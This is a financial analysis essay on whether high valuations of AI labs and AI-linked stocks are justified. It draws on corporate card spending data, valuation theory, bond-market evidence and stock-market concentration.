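The best independent evidence on business customers comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment and can see what its customers buy. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX's AI business. These shares can change quickly. Ramp (2026) says the number of its customers using Anthropic rose 142% in a year, which would put Anthropic's share at a little under 20% a year ago.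 SpaceX's share rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone.

Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that the index counts any payment in a month, so a company with one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. The index therefore measures how many companies buy from a lab, not the lab's share of revenue.

The figures also show that many companies buy from both labs. Only 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for any AI product in October, so at least 28.6% paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp. A company with accounts at both labs can move work from one to the other without signing anything new.

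The labs also depend on a small number of heavy spenders. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two labs' revenue, and most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median company in that group spent $10,200 per employee in October, compared with about $16 for the median company overall. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) gives the group's July figure, so its spending per employee rose by 38% in three months. Buyers with bills that large have a strong reason to bargain, and a downturn in start-up funding would hurt many of them at once.

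Some customers are already limiting their spending. The Information's *Is an AI Price War Brewing?* describes companies that cap usage, route work to cheaper models and renegotiate contracts. Landymore mentions one that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month, and Bernstein and Cummings name AT&T among the large firms moving work to open models. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per token fell by 21% in a month, partly because they chose cheaper models. Their token spending rose by only 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI in October, so they bought over a quarter more tokens for about the same money. Anthropic's share price requires growth of about 3% a month for ten years. One month of data from one group of US businesses can't show that growth has stopped, but it fits the slower third quarter in Anthropic's accounts.

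Retention figures look even worse for the labs, though they are harder to interpret. Tunguz estimates that AI models keep between just under 10% and about 40% of their customers to the fifth month, compared with roughly 90% for business software and 80% for Facebook and Instagram. These figures track models rather than labs, so a customer who moves to the same lab's next model probably counts as lost. But Zhang and colleagues found that a developer's own newer models took only between a tenth and a third of the share that an older one lost, so most customers who leave a model on OpenRouter do go to a competitor.

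### The case for large profits

Optimists about the labs argue that customers will pay more for the best model. Suppose a task is worth $100 to a software company, and the best model succeeds 90% of the time and a cheaper one 80%. The better model is worth $10 more per task, so the company should pay up to $10 more for it, even if the cheaper one costs almost nothing. Customers do seem to behave this way. Labs' top models took 69.5% of Ramp customers' spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in capability multiplies a model's market share by about fifteen, while a 10% price increase costs the median model only about 7% of its sales. They doubt the second estimate, because a seller whose customers were that insensitive to price should already have raised its prices.

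This premium depends on the gap between models on the customer's own tasks. Once a cheap model also succeeds at a task 90% of the time, the best model is worth nothing extra for that task. The labs therefore have to keep finding harder work that customers will pay for, and Kharazian's data suggest that this is slow. Engineering teams still account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share has grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, but support teams can often use the cheaper models.

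Many forecasts also assume that AI agents will work around the clock, which would let sales grow far beyond what employees can use. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) finds that businesses' token use is steady from Monday to Friday and falls sharply at weekends, like the rest of their card spending. People still seem to start and supervise most of the work. Sales could grow if agents begin to work on their own, but the data show no sign of this yet.

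The second argument is that compute costs fall relative to revenue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, much slower than its revenue grew over the past year. It also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute can now run more agents. But compute costs rose relative to revenue in the latest quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about 59% of revenue. The ratio was 48% in the second quarter, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

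Optimists also expect companies to build the models into their work. Once a business has connected a model to its files, tested it and trained its staff, changing supplier is slow and risky. The number of companies spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic has risen from under 100 to 1,900 in a year. Damodaran notes that nobody has fully tested this loyalty, and that companies may cut spending on AI agents in a recession. Most of these customers have been with Anthropic for a year or less, so few have faced a difficult decision about renewing.

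The most ambitious argument for large profits is that a lab can use its best model to speed up its own research before anyone else can buy it. If each generation of models helps to build the next, a lead of a few months could grow into one that rivals can't close. Some evidence fits this argument. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single model loses 96% of its value a year, while the capability a developer carries from one model to the next loses only 40% to 50%, so that capability outlasts the lab's products.

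But the speed-up will raise profits only if it favours the leader. Competing labs also have strong models, and open-weight developers can use the previous best models within months. Raschka's measurements don't show the leaders pulling ahead so far, since the best open model was 71 days behind in mid-2024 and 64 days behind in November 2026. If research speeds up everywhere, each model becomes outdated sooner, every lab has to spend more to keep its position, and the benefit goes mostly to customers.

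### The big market delusion

Even a profitable industry can be a poor investment if buyers price every company in it as the winner. In *The Big Market Delusion*, Cornell and Damodaran (2020) argue that this happens because a large new market attracts founders and investors who are all overconfident about their own chances. Each company's price may look defensible by itself, but together the prices imply more revenue than the market can provide, and a correction follows.

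Their examples are e-commerce, online advertising and cannabis. These can illustrate how the delusion works but not how often big markets end this way, because the list would leave out markets where investors got the total right. Damodaran (2019) adds Uber, which justified its price with a potential market of more than $6 trillion.

To apply the argument to AI, I estimate how much revenue the companies need. Anthropic's price requires $1.5 trillion of revenue in 2036 at Damodaran's margin, and OpenAI would need $1 trillion to justify the $1.25 trillion valuation it is seeking. For SpaceX, I assume that half of its value at its IPO was for AI and that it needs revenue in the same proportion as OpenAI. The hyperscalers need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of extra AI revenue a year by 2030 to justify their spending. If Anthropic and OpenAI spend 40% of their revenue on compute, $1 trillion of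 the hyperscalers' revenue comes from them, so the table leaves that amount out to avoid counting it twice.

| Seller | Yearly sales to final customers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.5tn |
| OpenAI | $1.0tn |
| SpaceX's AI business | $0.7tn |
| Hyperscalers, excluding compute for the two labs | $1.4–2.0tn |
| **Total** | **$4.6–5.2tn** |

Damodaran estimated the AI market at $5 trillion to $6 trillion, so these companies would need between 77% and 104% of it. Chinese labs, companies that host open-weight models and hundreds of start-ups would have to share whatever was left. If the market reached only $3 trillion, investors would have paid for at least one and a half times the revenue available. The prices are therefore consistent with one another only if the market is close to the largest size Damodaran thinks reasonable and newcomers win very little of it. The hyperscalers' figure is for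 2030, and would be higher by 2036 if they kept building.

Even if each lab's price already allows for the chance of failure, the expected market shares of all the sellers can't add up to more than 100%. A lab with a 30% chance of winning half the market, for example, contributes an expected share of 15% to that total.

The delusion is about the companies' combined price, so it doesn't show which company is overpriced. Damodaran said in Excess Returns' *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon* that he expects an overall correction with a few winners. He guesses that one AI company in ten will look like Amazon in thirty years, and that it may be one nobody has heard of yet.

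### Would a few dominant sellers earn more?

The market for AI models is already concentrated. Based on August run rates, Anthropic had about a third of sales and OpenAI about a fifth. US competition authorities square each seller's percentage share, add up the results and call a market highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. The two labs alone contribute nearly 1,500, so one more seller with a fifth of the market would push the total above that threshold. Sales are even more concentrated by model, since the ten largest models take 88% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in a typical week.

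Economists expect a larger share to raise a seller's margin, because some of the customers that a price cut attracts would have come from the seller's own other products. Zhang and colleagues use a standard formula for this:

Gross margin = 1 / (λ × (1 − S) + ε)

Here S is the seller's market share, λ is how strongly buyers react to one seller's price, and ε is how much less they use when prices rise. If, for illustration, λ is 3 and ε is zero, a lab with 10% of the market would earn a gross margin of 37%, and a lab with 40% would earn 56%. If λ were 4.5 instead, the larger lab's margin would be only 37%. Cheap open models make buyers more sensitive to price, so they can cancel the higher margin that comes with a large market share.

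Gross margin also has to pay for training, and a few rivals of similar size can spend most of it trying to overtake one another. Concentration would help shareholders much more if one lab pulled clearly ahead and the others stopped competing, but so far the lead has changed too often for that to happen. Tunguz calculates that the best model stays on top for 41 days on average. In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter, then lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks when Anthropic released a successor and rivals released new models.

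If one or two labs became dominant, regulators could limit their profits. They could block mergers between labs, stop cloud companies from raising their stakes in the labs, or forbid contracts that tie customers to one supplier. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bars cloud companies from charging customers to switch provider. But regulation can also protect large labs. Anthropic can more easily afford safety rules with high fixed costs than a start-up can, and restrictions on open-weight models would remove the labs' cheapest competition.

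An investor who values a lab by averaging several scenarios should be careful with the best one, because a lab with half the market and a 40% margin would be a likely target for competition authorities and might not keep that margin for long.

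## Can high prices be rational when the future is very uncertain?

A company's average value across several scenarios can be well above its value in the most likely one, because its owners can gain far more than they can lose. Economists have used this and related arguments to defend share prices that looked absurd next to a single forecast. Anthropic's market price on 4 December was $2.3 trillion, while Damodaran's forecast gives $1.6 trillion once the money from the IPO and the partners is included. Such arguments would therefore need to explain a gap of about $0.7 trillion.

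### Uncertain growth

Suppose a share's dividend grows at a constant rate forever and investors require a 10% annual return. If growth is certain to be 5%, the share is worth 20 times next year's dividend. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth either 12.5 or 50 times the dividend, or about 31 times on average. Uncertainty raises the share's value even though average growth is still 5%, because three extra points of growth add 30 to the multiple while three fewer subtract only 7.5.

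In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, Pastor and Veronesi (2004) used this effect to defend the technology share prices of 2000. In their opening example, investors require a return of 20% a year and pay 50 times next year's dividend. If they know the dividend growth rate, it must be 18% to justify that price. If they are unsure of it, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough.

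Most of the effect in that example comes from growth that no company can sustain. A 7% chance of growth between 19% and 20% a year forever supplies over 60% of the share's value. Even 8% is too fast to last forever. If the growth rate in the first example holds for only twenty years and then settles at 4%, certain growth of 5% is worth 18.6 times the dividend, and the gamble between 2% and 8% is worth 20.0 times. Uncertainty then adds 7% to the value, compared with 56% when the growth never ends.

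The full model values a company by its ratio of market value to book value, and assumes investors don't know how profitable the company will be on average. It limits success by assuming a 5% chance each year that competitors arrive and wipe out all the company's above-normal profits, after which its shares are worth only book value. A company has about a one-in-seven chance of avoiding this for forty years, and uncertainty about average profitability matters most for companies that last this long.

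When the Nasdaq index peaked on 10 March 2000, its companies traded at 8.55 times book value. Pastor and Veronesi modelled this valuation by assuming an equity premium of 3% and an expected return on book value 3 percentage points a year higher for Nasdaq companies than for other listed companies. Their model gives a ratio of only 4.87 if investors were certain of that extra return, but 8.55 if their uncertainty about it had a standard deviation of 3.38 percentage points.

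Anyone can pick a level of uncertainty that fits a price, so the model was also checked against volatility. Greater uncertainty makes prices swing more, because each piece of news changes investors' beliefs by more. With uncertainty of 3.38 points, the model implies volatility of 46.7% a year, compared with about 25% without uncertainty. Actual volatility was 41.5% in March 2000 and 47.0% over 2000 as a whole. This is decent evidence for the theory, although the assumptions were chosen to fit both the price and the volatility.

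The theory works less well for some individual companies. The prices of Amazon and Priceline made sense only if investors expected each to earn about 10 percentage points a year more than ordinary companies, even though both were making huge losses. Yahoo's price, by contrast, required only a one-in-152 chance of matching the profitability Microsoft had achieved over the previous twelve years. The theory also needs a low equity premium. In the model, 3 percentage points of uncertainty raise the value of an average company by 41% when the premium is 1%, but by only 8% when the premium is 8%.

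The later fall in prices is consistent with the theory. Nasdaq companies' return on book value dropped from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. In response, investors as uncertain as the model assumes would have cut the expected advantage from 3 points to 0.9, and prices would have fallen a long way even if everyone had been rational.

Growth uncertainty could explain part of the gap between Anthropic's market price and its estimated value. Damodaran's forecast has revenue growing by about 34% a year to $1 trillion in 2036. If growth is instead equally likely to be 24% or 44%, revenue ends at about $450 billion or $2.0 trillion, an average of $1.2 trillion. In the reconstruction, that raises the company's value from $1.6 trillion to $1.9 trillion. An even chance of 19% or 49% growth raises it to about $2.4 trillion, enough to justify the market price. But this assumes a 50% chance that revenue reaches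 $2.8 trillion, about half of the AI market that Damodaran assumed when valuing SpaceX.

This adjustment is right only if $1 trillion is the median outcome. If it is the average, it already includes the chance of a huge success, and adding more for uncertainty counts that chance twice.

### The right to change plans

A single forecast assumes that a company follows one plan, but managers can expand if demand is strong and stop if it is weak. The right to make such a decision later is called a real option. Finance Professor Blog (2004) compared Pastor and Veronesi's result to option pricing, because options also gain value from uncertainty. The two effects are separate, though, because uncertain growth raises a company's value even if its managers have no choices to make.

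Suppose a lab is considering building a data centre next year for $100 billion. By then it will know whether demand is strong or weak. The data centre will be worth $160 billion if demand is strong and $20 billion if it is weak. The two cases are equally likely, so its average value is $90 billion, and a lab relying on a single forecast would reject it. The value of the project depends on how much the lab has already promised to pay.

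| What the lab has promised | Gain if demand is strong | Gain if demand is weak | Value today at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60bn | 0 | $27bn |
| At least $40bn, even if it cancels | $60bn | −$40bn | $9bn |
| The full $100bn | $60bn | −$80bn | −$9bn |

The option is worth $27 billion to a lab that has made no commitments. A minimum payment of $60 billion would eliminate that value.

Anthropic is somewhere between the first and last rows, because it can end some of its compute contracts but owes minimum payments under others. SpaceX can also end its contract with Anthropic, which lowers Anthropic's value, since SpaceX would be most likely to do so when compute is scarce and Anthropic needs it most.

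Anthropic could rent out compute it doesn't need. But a collapse in demand for AI would probably also push down the market price of compute, so Anthropic would earn less from renting it out just when it needed the money. The hyperscalers have more freedom, because much of the trillions they plan to spend through 2030 is not yet spent or under contract. Real options are therefore a better defence of a cloud company's share price than of Anthropic's.

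The option to expand into new markets is harder to value. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, point out that a valuation may leave out growth options, so a price above it doesn't prove a bubble. But the right to enter a market is worth much less when rivals can enter it with similar models. And if a forecast has a lab earning $1.5 trillion, it presumably already includes success in many of those markets.

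### AI shares as insurance

People buy home insurance even though it pays out less on average than it costs, because it pays when they need the money. AI shares could work the same way if AI companies do best in a future where AI pushes down wages or other companies' profits.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI halves an investor's income next year. An extra dollar would then matter about twice as much to them. For each dollar they were certain to receive, they would pay 87 cents today if next year were normal and $1.74 if their income had halved. Two shares each pay $100 on average:

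| | Normal year (90%) | Income halved (10%) | Price today | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary share | $105 | $55 | $91.80 | 9.0% |
| AI share | $95 | $145 | $99.60 | 0.4% |

The price of the AI share is 0.9 × 0.87 × $95 + 0.1 × 1.74 × $145, or about $99.60. The investor pays more for it than for the ordinary share and accepts an expected return of almost zero, even though nobody has misjudged what either share will pay.

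A much smaller effect than this would justify Anthropic's price. If Damodaran's forecast is right, a buyer at $126 earns about 8.2% a year, compared with the 9.74% he thinks investors should require. Investors would have to give up only about 1.5 points a year in return for the insurance, which makes this the most promising of the defences, at least in theory.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies the idea to a model of the whole economy. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from his instructions. In the model, a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce, has a small chance of occurring each year. If it occurs, total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Most of the gain goes to founders and early investors, whose holdings the public can't buy. Listed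 AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, which makes their stock a partial hedge against the household's loss.

If the yearly chance of a singularity were 1%, AI shares would trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. At a 0.1% chance, the ratios would be 10.4 and 9.8. The possibility of human extinction narrows the gap, because investors would not live to benefit from their shares. If one singularity in five caused extinction, the ratios at a 1% chance would be 20.5 and 12.0.

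These numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its size in today's market. Chen's settings imply a safe interest rate above 10% a year after inflation, several times what governments pay to borrow.

AI shares may also fail as insurance in practice. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) note in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the winning company may not be listed, that labs may have promised to give away very large profits, and that a government might nationalise a company that became powerful enough. Any of these would stop the shares from paying out when their owners needed the money. Chen also finds that the AI premium shrinks if the government taxes AI owners and gives the money to households, who then need less insurance.

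Another problem is that the people who most need this insurance mostly don't set share prices. The people who own most shares tend to be wealthy and rely less on wages, so AI that replaces workers might make them richer. Insurance against damage to other companies' profits would suit them better. The premium also depends on the public being unable to buy the most successful AI companies, so it should shrink now that Anthropic is listed.

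### Fast growth should raise interest rates

The arguments so far hold the interest rate fixed. But if people expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Chow and colleagues use a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

Real interest rate = ρ + growth / σ

Here ρ measures impatience, and σ measures how willing people are to shift their spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% per person gives a real rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%, and $100 due in ten years would be worth less than $7 today. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people save less when they doubt they will live to spend the money.

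Evidence from up to 89 countries supports a weaker version of the link between expected growth and real interest rates. When forecasters raised a country's expected long-run growth by one percentage point, its real interest rate rose by about half a point on average. Growth forecasts explained no more than a tenth of the changes in rates, so other influences can easily hide the link.

Faster growth raises the average share price if σ is above 1 and lowers it if σ is below 1. Suppose ρ is 4% and growth, for both the economy and dividends, rises from 2% to 3%. If σ is 0.5, the real rate rises from 8% to 10%, and shares fall from 16.7 times next year's dividend to 14.3. If σ is 1.5, the rate rises by less than growth does, and shares rise from 30 times next year's dividend to 33. One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, but the paper's formula and example are clear. Economists haven't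 settled on a value for σ, and the paper cites estimates as low as 0.1.

The effect on Anthropic is smaller than the theory might suggest. If long-run growth in the reconstruction rises by one percentage point and the discount rate by half a point, the value falls by about 4%, because Anthropic has to reinvest more to grow faster. But this calculation holds 2036 revenue fixed, and an AI boom large enough to speed up the whole economy would probably raise that revenue too.

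### Do markets expect explosive growth?

Bond prices show little sign of it. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds mean either that transformative AI is decades away or that markets are badly wrong. Treasury bonds now yield about 5% including inflation, so under the settings above, investors expect growth well below 4%. Silicon Valley expects much faster growth. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still explaining why interest rates did not reflect that expectation.

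*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this more directly. The latest version, from July 2026, examines US bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Random dates rarely produce a pattern this strong, but the result is weaker over longer periods and under a stricter test.

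The interest-rate argument implies the opposite. In the simplest model, the fall in yields means that each release either reduced expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or made extreme outcomes less likely. The fall doesn't show whether those extreme outcomes would be good or bad. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, shows that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on bond prices because money stops mattering in both.

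Other explanations fit the bond data without pessimism about growth. AI gains may go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy bonds. Faster growth would also improve the US government's finances, since tax revenue rises much faster than spending. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. On that estimate, an average fall in yields of 0.09 points per release would correspond to only about 0.01 points of extra growth.

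Björkegren (2025) finds in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fall after releases of closed models and rise after releases of open ones. This difference is hard to explain by AI progress alone, and fits the view that investors care about who gets the profits. Theory also gives a reason to expect higher rates eventually. Maresca (2025) concludes in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that expecting transformative AI could push rates up well before it arrives.

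The strongest evidence that companies expect fast growth is their investment. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who calculate that technology companies' AI spending makes sense only if they expect high GDP growth, though with a lot of uncertainty. Those companies may be more optimistic than bond investors, or they may be wrong.

However, high AI share prices don't require fast economic growth. Andrews and Farboodi point out that AI firms could become very profitable by doing workers' jobs slightly more cheaply, which would move income from wages to profits without raising growth much. Interest rates would not change, and this is also the case in which AI shares work best as insurance. There is little sign of this in share prices so far. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved clearly around the 30 releases, though share prices are noisy enough to hide a modest effect.

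### Telling these theories from a bubble

Critics reply that this theory doesn't explain prices, because it can justify any price by assuming the right degree of uncertainty about growth. Chen's model can even justify an infinite price. If a singularity multiplies total consumption by ten but halves the household's consumption, the household would pay any finite price for the insurance that AI stocks provide.

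Sceptics face a similar problem. Wang and Chen cite Fama's argument that any test of whether prices are too high also tests an assumption about the return investors should require. If Anthropic looks 40% overpriced at a required return of 9.74%, either the price or the required return may be wrong.

The theories are still useful if they rule something out, and each of them does.

| If high prices reflect | Investors should see | A bubble would more likely bring |
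|---|---|---|
| Uncertain growth | Multiples that fall as results arrive, and large price moves on company news | Multiples that rise without news |
| Real options | Higher prices, relative to forecasts, for firms that can still cancel their plans | Price rises when firms commit to spend more |
| Insurance | AI shares that rise when AI hurts wages or other firms, and buyers who expect low returns | Buyers who expect high returns |
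| Explosive growth | Real interest rates that rise along with AI shares | AI shares that rise alone |

*This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) draws the first prediction from Pastor and Veronesi's work, that the valuation multiples of AI shares should fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Anthropic's valuation as a multiple of run-rate revenue fell slightly between February and the IPO, but the multiple then rose about 70% in seven trading days with no new accounts published. News about models or customers might explain part of that rise, but uncertainty about the 2030s can't have changed so much in a week and a half.

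The volatility check that supported Pastor and Veronesi's argument is of little use for Anthropic at present. Its share price is very volatile, as the theory requires, but so few shares are available to trade that it would be volatile anyway. The end of the first lock-up on 15 December will be a better test. The date has been public since the IPO, so under any of these theories the price should already allow for it. A large fall that day without other news would suggest that scarcity had been keeping the price high.

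The most useful evidence on whether investors hold Anthropic as insurance would be a survey asking buyers what return they expect. Those who hold it as insurance should expect to earn less than on other shares, while those caught up in a bubble should expect to earn more. Analysts' price targets are a poor substitute. They imply only a small gain, which fits the insurance explanation, but most of the same analysts rate the shares a buy, which suggests they recommend them for the expected return.

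## What does the stock market's concentration in AI-linked firms show?

The size of a few AI-linked companies relative to the rest of the stock market is weak evidence of a bubble, because a company can come to make up a large share of the market by earning a large share of the profits. Sceptics often cite this concentration, but it is more useful for judging how much damage a fall in AI shares would do. Nearly half of the money in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, is in companies linked to AI.

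### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the ten largest companies' share of an index's total value. The Herfindahl index also reflects how value is spread among those ten and among the rest. It is the sum of the squares of each company's weight, or share of the total. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the effective number of stocks, which is how many equal-sized companies would be just as concentrated.

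Suppose ten companies each make up 4% of an index and another 490 share the remaining 60% equally. The ten contribute 10 × 0.04² = 0.016 to the sum of squared weights, and the 490 contribute only about 0.0007. The effective number is therefore 1/0.0167, or about 60. An investor in this index holds 500 companies but is roughly as protected against one company's bad luck as someone with 60 equal holdings. If the ten still made up 40% but ranged in size from 8% down to 1%, the effective number would be about 46.

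These measures don't show whether the companies depend on the same thing. Suppose the AI-linked half of an index has a volatility of 25% a year and the other half 15%. The index's volatility is about 15% if the halves move independently, and about 19% if they have a correlation of 0.8. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) finds that the correlation between AI-related companies and the rest turned slightly negative over the past year. The index has therefore been steadier than its concentration suggests, though this may not last in a crash, when shares tend to fall together.

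### How concentrated the market is

Carlson's *It's a Concentrated World* (2026) put the top ten at almost 40% of the S&P 500 in September 2026, up from 17% in 2015. Greenberg's *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (2026) reported a record 43% in July. Share prices may have moved between the two dates, and the two sources may also count differently, for example by treating Alphabet's two share classes as one company or two.

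*Stock Market Concentration* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2024) and *Stock Market Concentration Has Surpassed Its 1930s Peak. Should Investors Worry?* (Morningstar, 2026) provide the longer history.

| Date | Top ten's share | Market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 38% | all US shares, estimate | Mauboussin and Callahan |
| May 1932 | 37.3% | all US shares | Morningstar |
| 1963 | 30% | all US shares | Mauboussin and Callahan |
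| 1993 | 12% | all US shares | Mauboussin and Callahan |
| 2023 | 27% | all US shares | Mauboussin and Callahan |
| October 2025 | 37.7% | all US shares | Morningstar |
| September 2026 | almost 40% | S&P 500 | Carlson |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because the top ten always make up a larger share of a 500-company index than of the whole market. Even so, concentration is about as high as it has been since 1900, and it has risen unusually fast.

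Bianco estimates that 41 AI-linked companies made up 48.68% of the S&P 500 in October, using a list by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan. The list has 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. The estimate includes each company's whole market value, even the part that comes from businesses with little connection to AI. Bianco adds this group to a Bank of America chart of earlier booms and finds that only the nineteenth-century railways had a larger share. But Bianco's group is broader than the one the bank used for today's market, which makes today's concentration look more extreme.

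Most other countries' markets are more concentrated than the American one. Mauboussin and Callahan cite a study of 47 markets between 1989 and 2011 in which the ten largest stocks made up 48% of the market on average. In the early 2000s, Nokia alone was about two-thirds of the Finnish market. Carlson finds that only Japan and India are less concentrated than the United States today, and that South Korea's top ten stocks make up around 80% of its market.

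Many small countries have only a few large companies, so a concentrated stock market there is weak evidence of overpricing. Investors in those countries can also spread their money abroad, but this does less to avoid concentration in US companies. In 2023, US companies made up about 60% of the world's stock-market value and nine of the ten largest companies in a leading world index, so even an investor in a global fund depends heavily on a few large US companies.

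### Do the largest companies earn their weight?

Carlson reports that the top ten companies account for almost 40% of both market value and profits. They therefore have about the same price-to-earnings ratio as the other companies taken together. If the top ten had bubble prices and the rest did not, their share of market value should be well above their share of profits.

Mauboussin and Callahan use economic profit, which is what a company earns beyond the cost of its capital. A company that earns 13% on $1,000 of capital that costs it 8% makes an economic profit of $50. In 2023 the ten largest companies had 27% of market value and 69% of economic profit, $331 billion out of $481 billion. The second figure overstates the leaders' share, because companies that earn less than their cost of capital reduce the total. Ordinary profits are a fairer measure, and the leaders' share of those still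 supports their share of market value.

The market's largest companies were much more expensive in the dot-com boom than they are today. At the end of 1999 Microsoft traded at 65 times the next year's expected profit, General Electric at 42 and Cisco at 97. At the end of 2023 the three largest companies traded at between 21 and 31 times. In August 2026 Alphabet's market value was about 34 times its profit over the past year, Microsoft's 28 and Nvidia's about 42. Ratios based on past profits are higher than those based on forecasts when profits are growing, so the 2026 figures overstate how expensive today's leaders are compared with those of 1999.

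This test can still miss a bubble. If every stock were twice as expensive as it should be, the leaders' shares of market value and profit would still match. The profits may also be temporary. Nvidia's come largely from the data-centre spending of other companies in the top ten, and would shrink if that spending turned out to be excessive. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) finds especially strong statistical signs of a bubble in Alphabet and TSMC, both very profitable companies.

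The test also leaves out the companies whose prices depend most on future profits. Sarkar and Wells list the March 2026 market values of twelve technology and chip companies, totalling about $25 trillion. Tesla and Palantir, the two of the twelve whose prices depend most on future growth, account for only 7% of the total. Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI together are worth about $5 trillion, using Anthropic's price on 4 December, SpaceX's at its IPO and OpenAI's in March. None of them was in the S&P 500 in September. The index's concentration therefore mostly reflects companies with large profits, and Anthropic's price could halve without changing it much.

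### How much of the growth comes from AI

Profits have also been growing quickly outside the largest companies. The data firm FactSet estimated on 19 October that S&P 500 profits rose 29% in the year to the third quarter. The figure was 27.7% for the 493 companies outside the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), according to Nordqvist (2026, *Why strong headline earnings growth needs a closer look*). By 4 November, profits at the 493 were on track to grow faster than those at the seven for the first time in years (Laidley 2026, *Third-Quarter Earnings Are Going Well—Unless You're Big Tech*).

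But some of the 493 also depend on AI, including the memory-chip maker Micron, which supplies data centres. Without Micron and Nvidia, earnings growth in the whole index falls from 29% to 20%. The London Stock Exchange Group's data arm attributes 5.79 percentage points of the index's growth to Micron alone, according to EconoTimes' *Micron and Nvidia Lead Nearly 35% of S&P 500 Earnings Growth Forecast* (2026). If the 493 earned about three-quarters of the index's profits a year ago, their growth without Micron was about 20%, so profits in the rest of the market are also growing quickly.

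The hyperscalers' stakes in AI labs also distort the figures. The Magnificent Seven's profits grew 61.0% in the first quarter, compared with the 22.4% that analysts had expected at the end of March. FactSet notes that it used the profits Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reported under standard accounting rules, which include changes in the value of some investments. Amazon's second-quarter gain on its Anthropic stake was of this kind. Part of the leaders' share of profits therefore depends on Anthropic's share price and would turn into losses if that price fell.

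### Does high concentration predict low returns?

The S&P 500 has returned more while concentration was rising than while it was falling. Mauboussin and Callahan report that it returned 23.5% a year from 1994 to 1999, as concentration rose, and 3.6% a year from 2000 to 2013, as concentration fell, compared with an average of 11.4% from 1950 to 2023. This pattern is of little use to investors because nobody knows when concentration has peaked until years later. In Morningstar's history, one peak came in 1932, about three years after the crash of 1929 and too late to warn investors.

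Evidence on the largest companies' own shares is more relevant. From 1950 to 2023, the largest company at the end of one year trailed the S&P 500 by an average of 1.9 percentage points over the next year. The second largest beat it by 2.6 points and the third by 1.6. From 2014 to 2023, however, the largest company beat the index by an average of 15.9 points a year. Starting prices made a big difference. Cisco's shareholders lost 5.6% a year from the beginning of 2000 to the end of 2013, or about 55% in total, while Microsoft's lost 1.0% a year.

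Mauboussin and Callahan also ask whether concentration used to be too low. They calculate that if investors in 2013 had foreseen the next ten years, the top ten would have made up 18.1% of the market instead of 13.6%. They acknowledge the problem that this assumes prices at the end of 2023 were right, which is the point in dispute.

The best-known forecast that relies on concentration came from Goldman Sachs in October 2024, which predicted that the S&P 500 would return 3% a year over ten years, with a range from −1% to 7%. Garaca Djurdjevic and Penny (2024) quote its analysts as calling concentration "one of the main drags on our return forecast". If Goldman had left concentration out, its forecast would have been about 7%. It reasoned that companies rarely keep up high growth and profit margins for long, as The Daily Upside reports, and that concentrated markets have tended to be more volatile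 afterwards.

The first reason is a good one if investors overlook it when they set prices. The second, higher volatility, is a less convincing reason for low returns. If investors noticed the extra risk, they would pay less for the shares today and earn higher returns later. Volatility leads to low returns only if investors overlook it now and notice it later.

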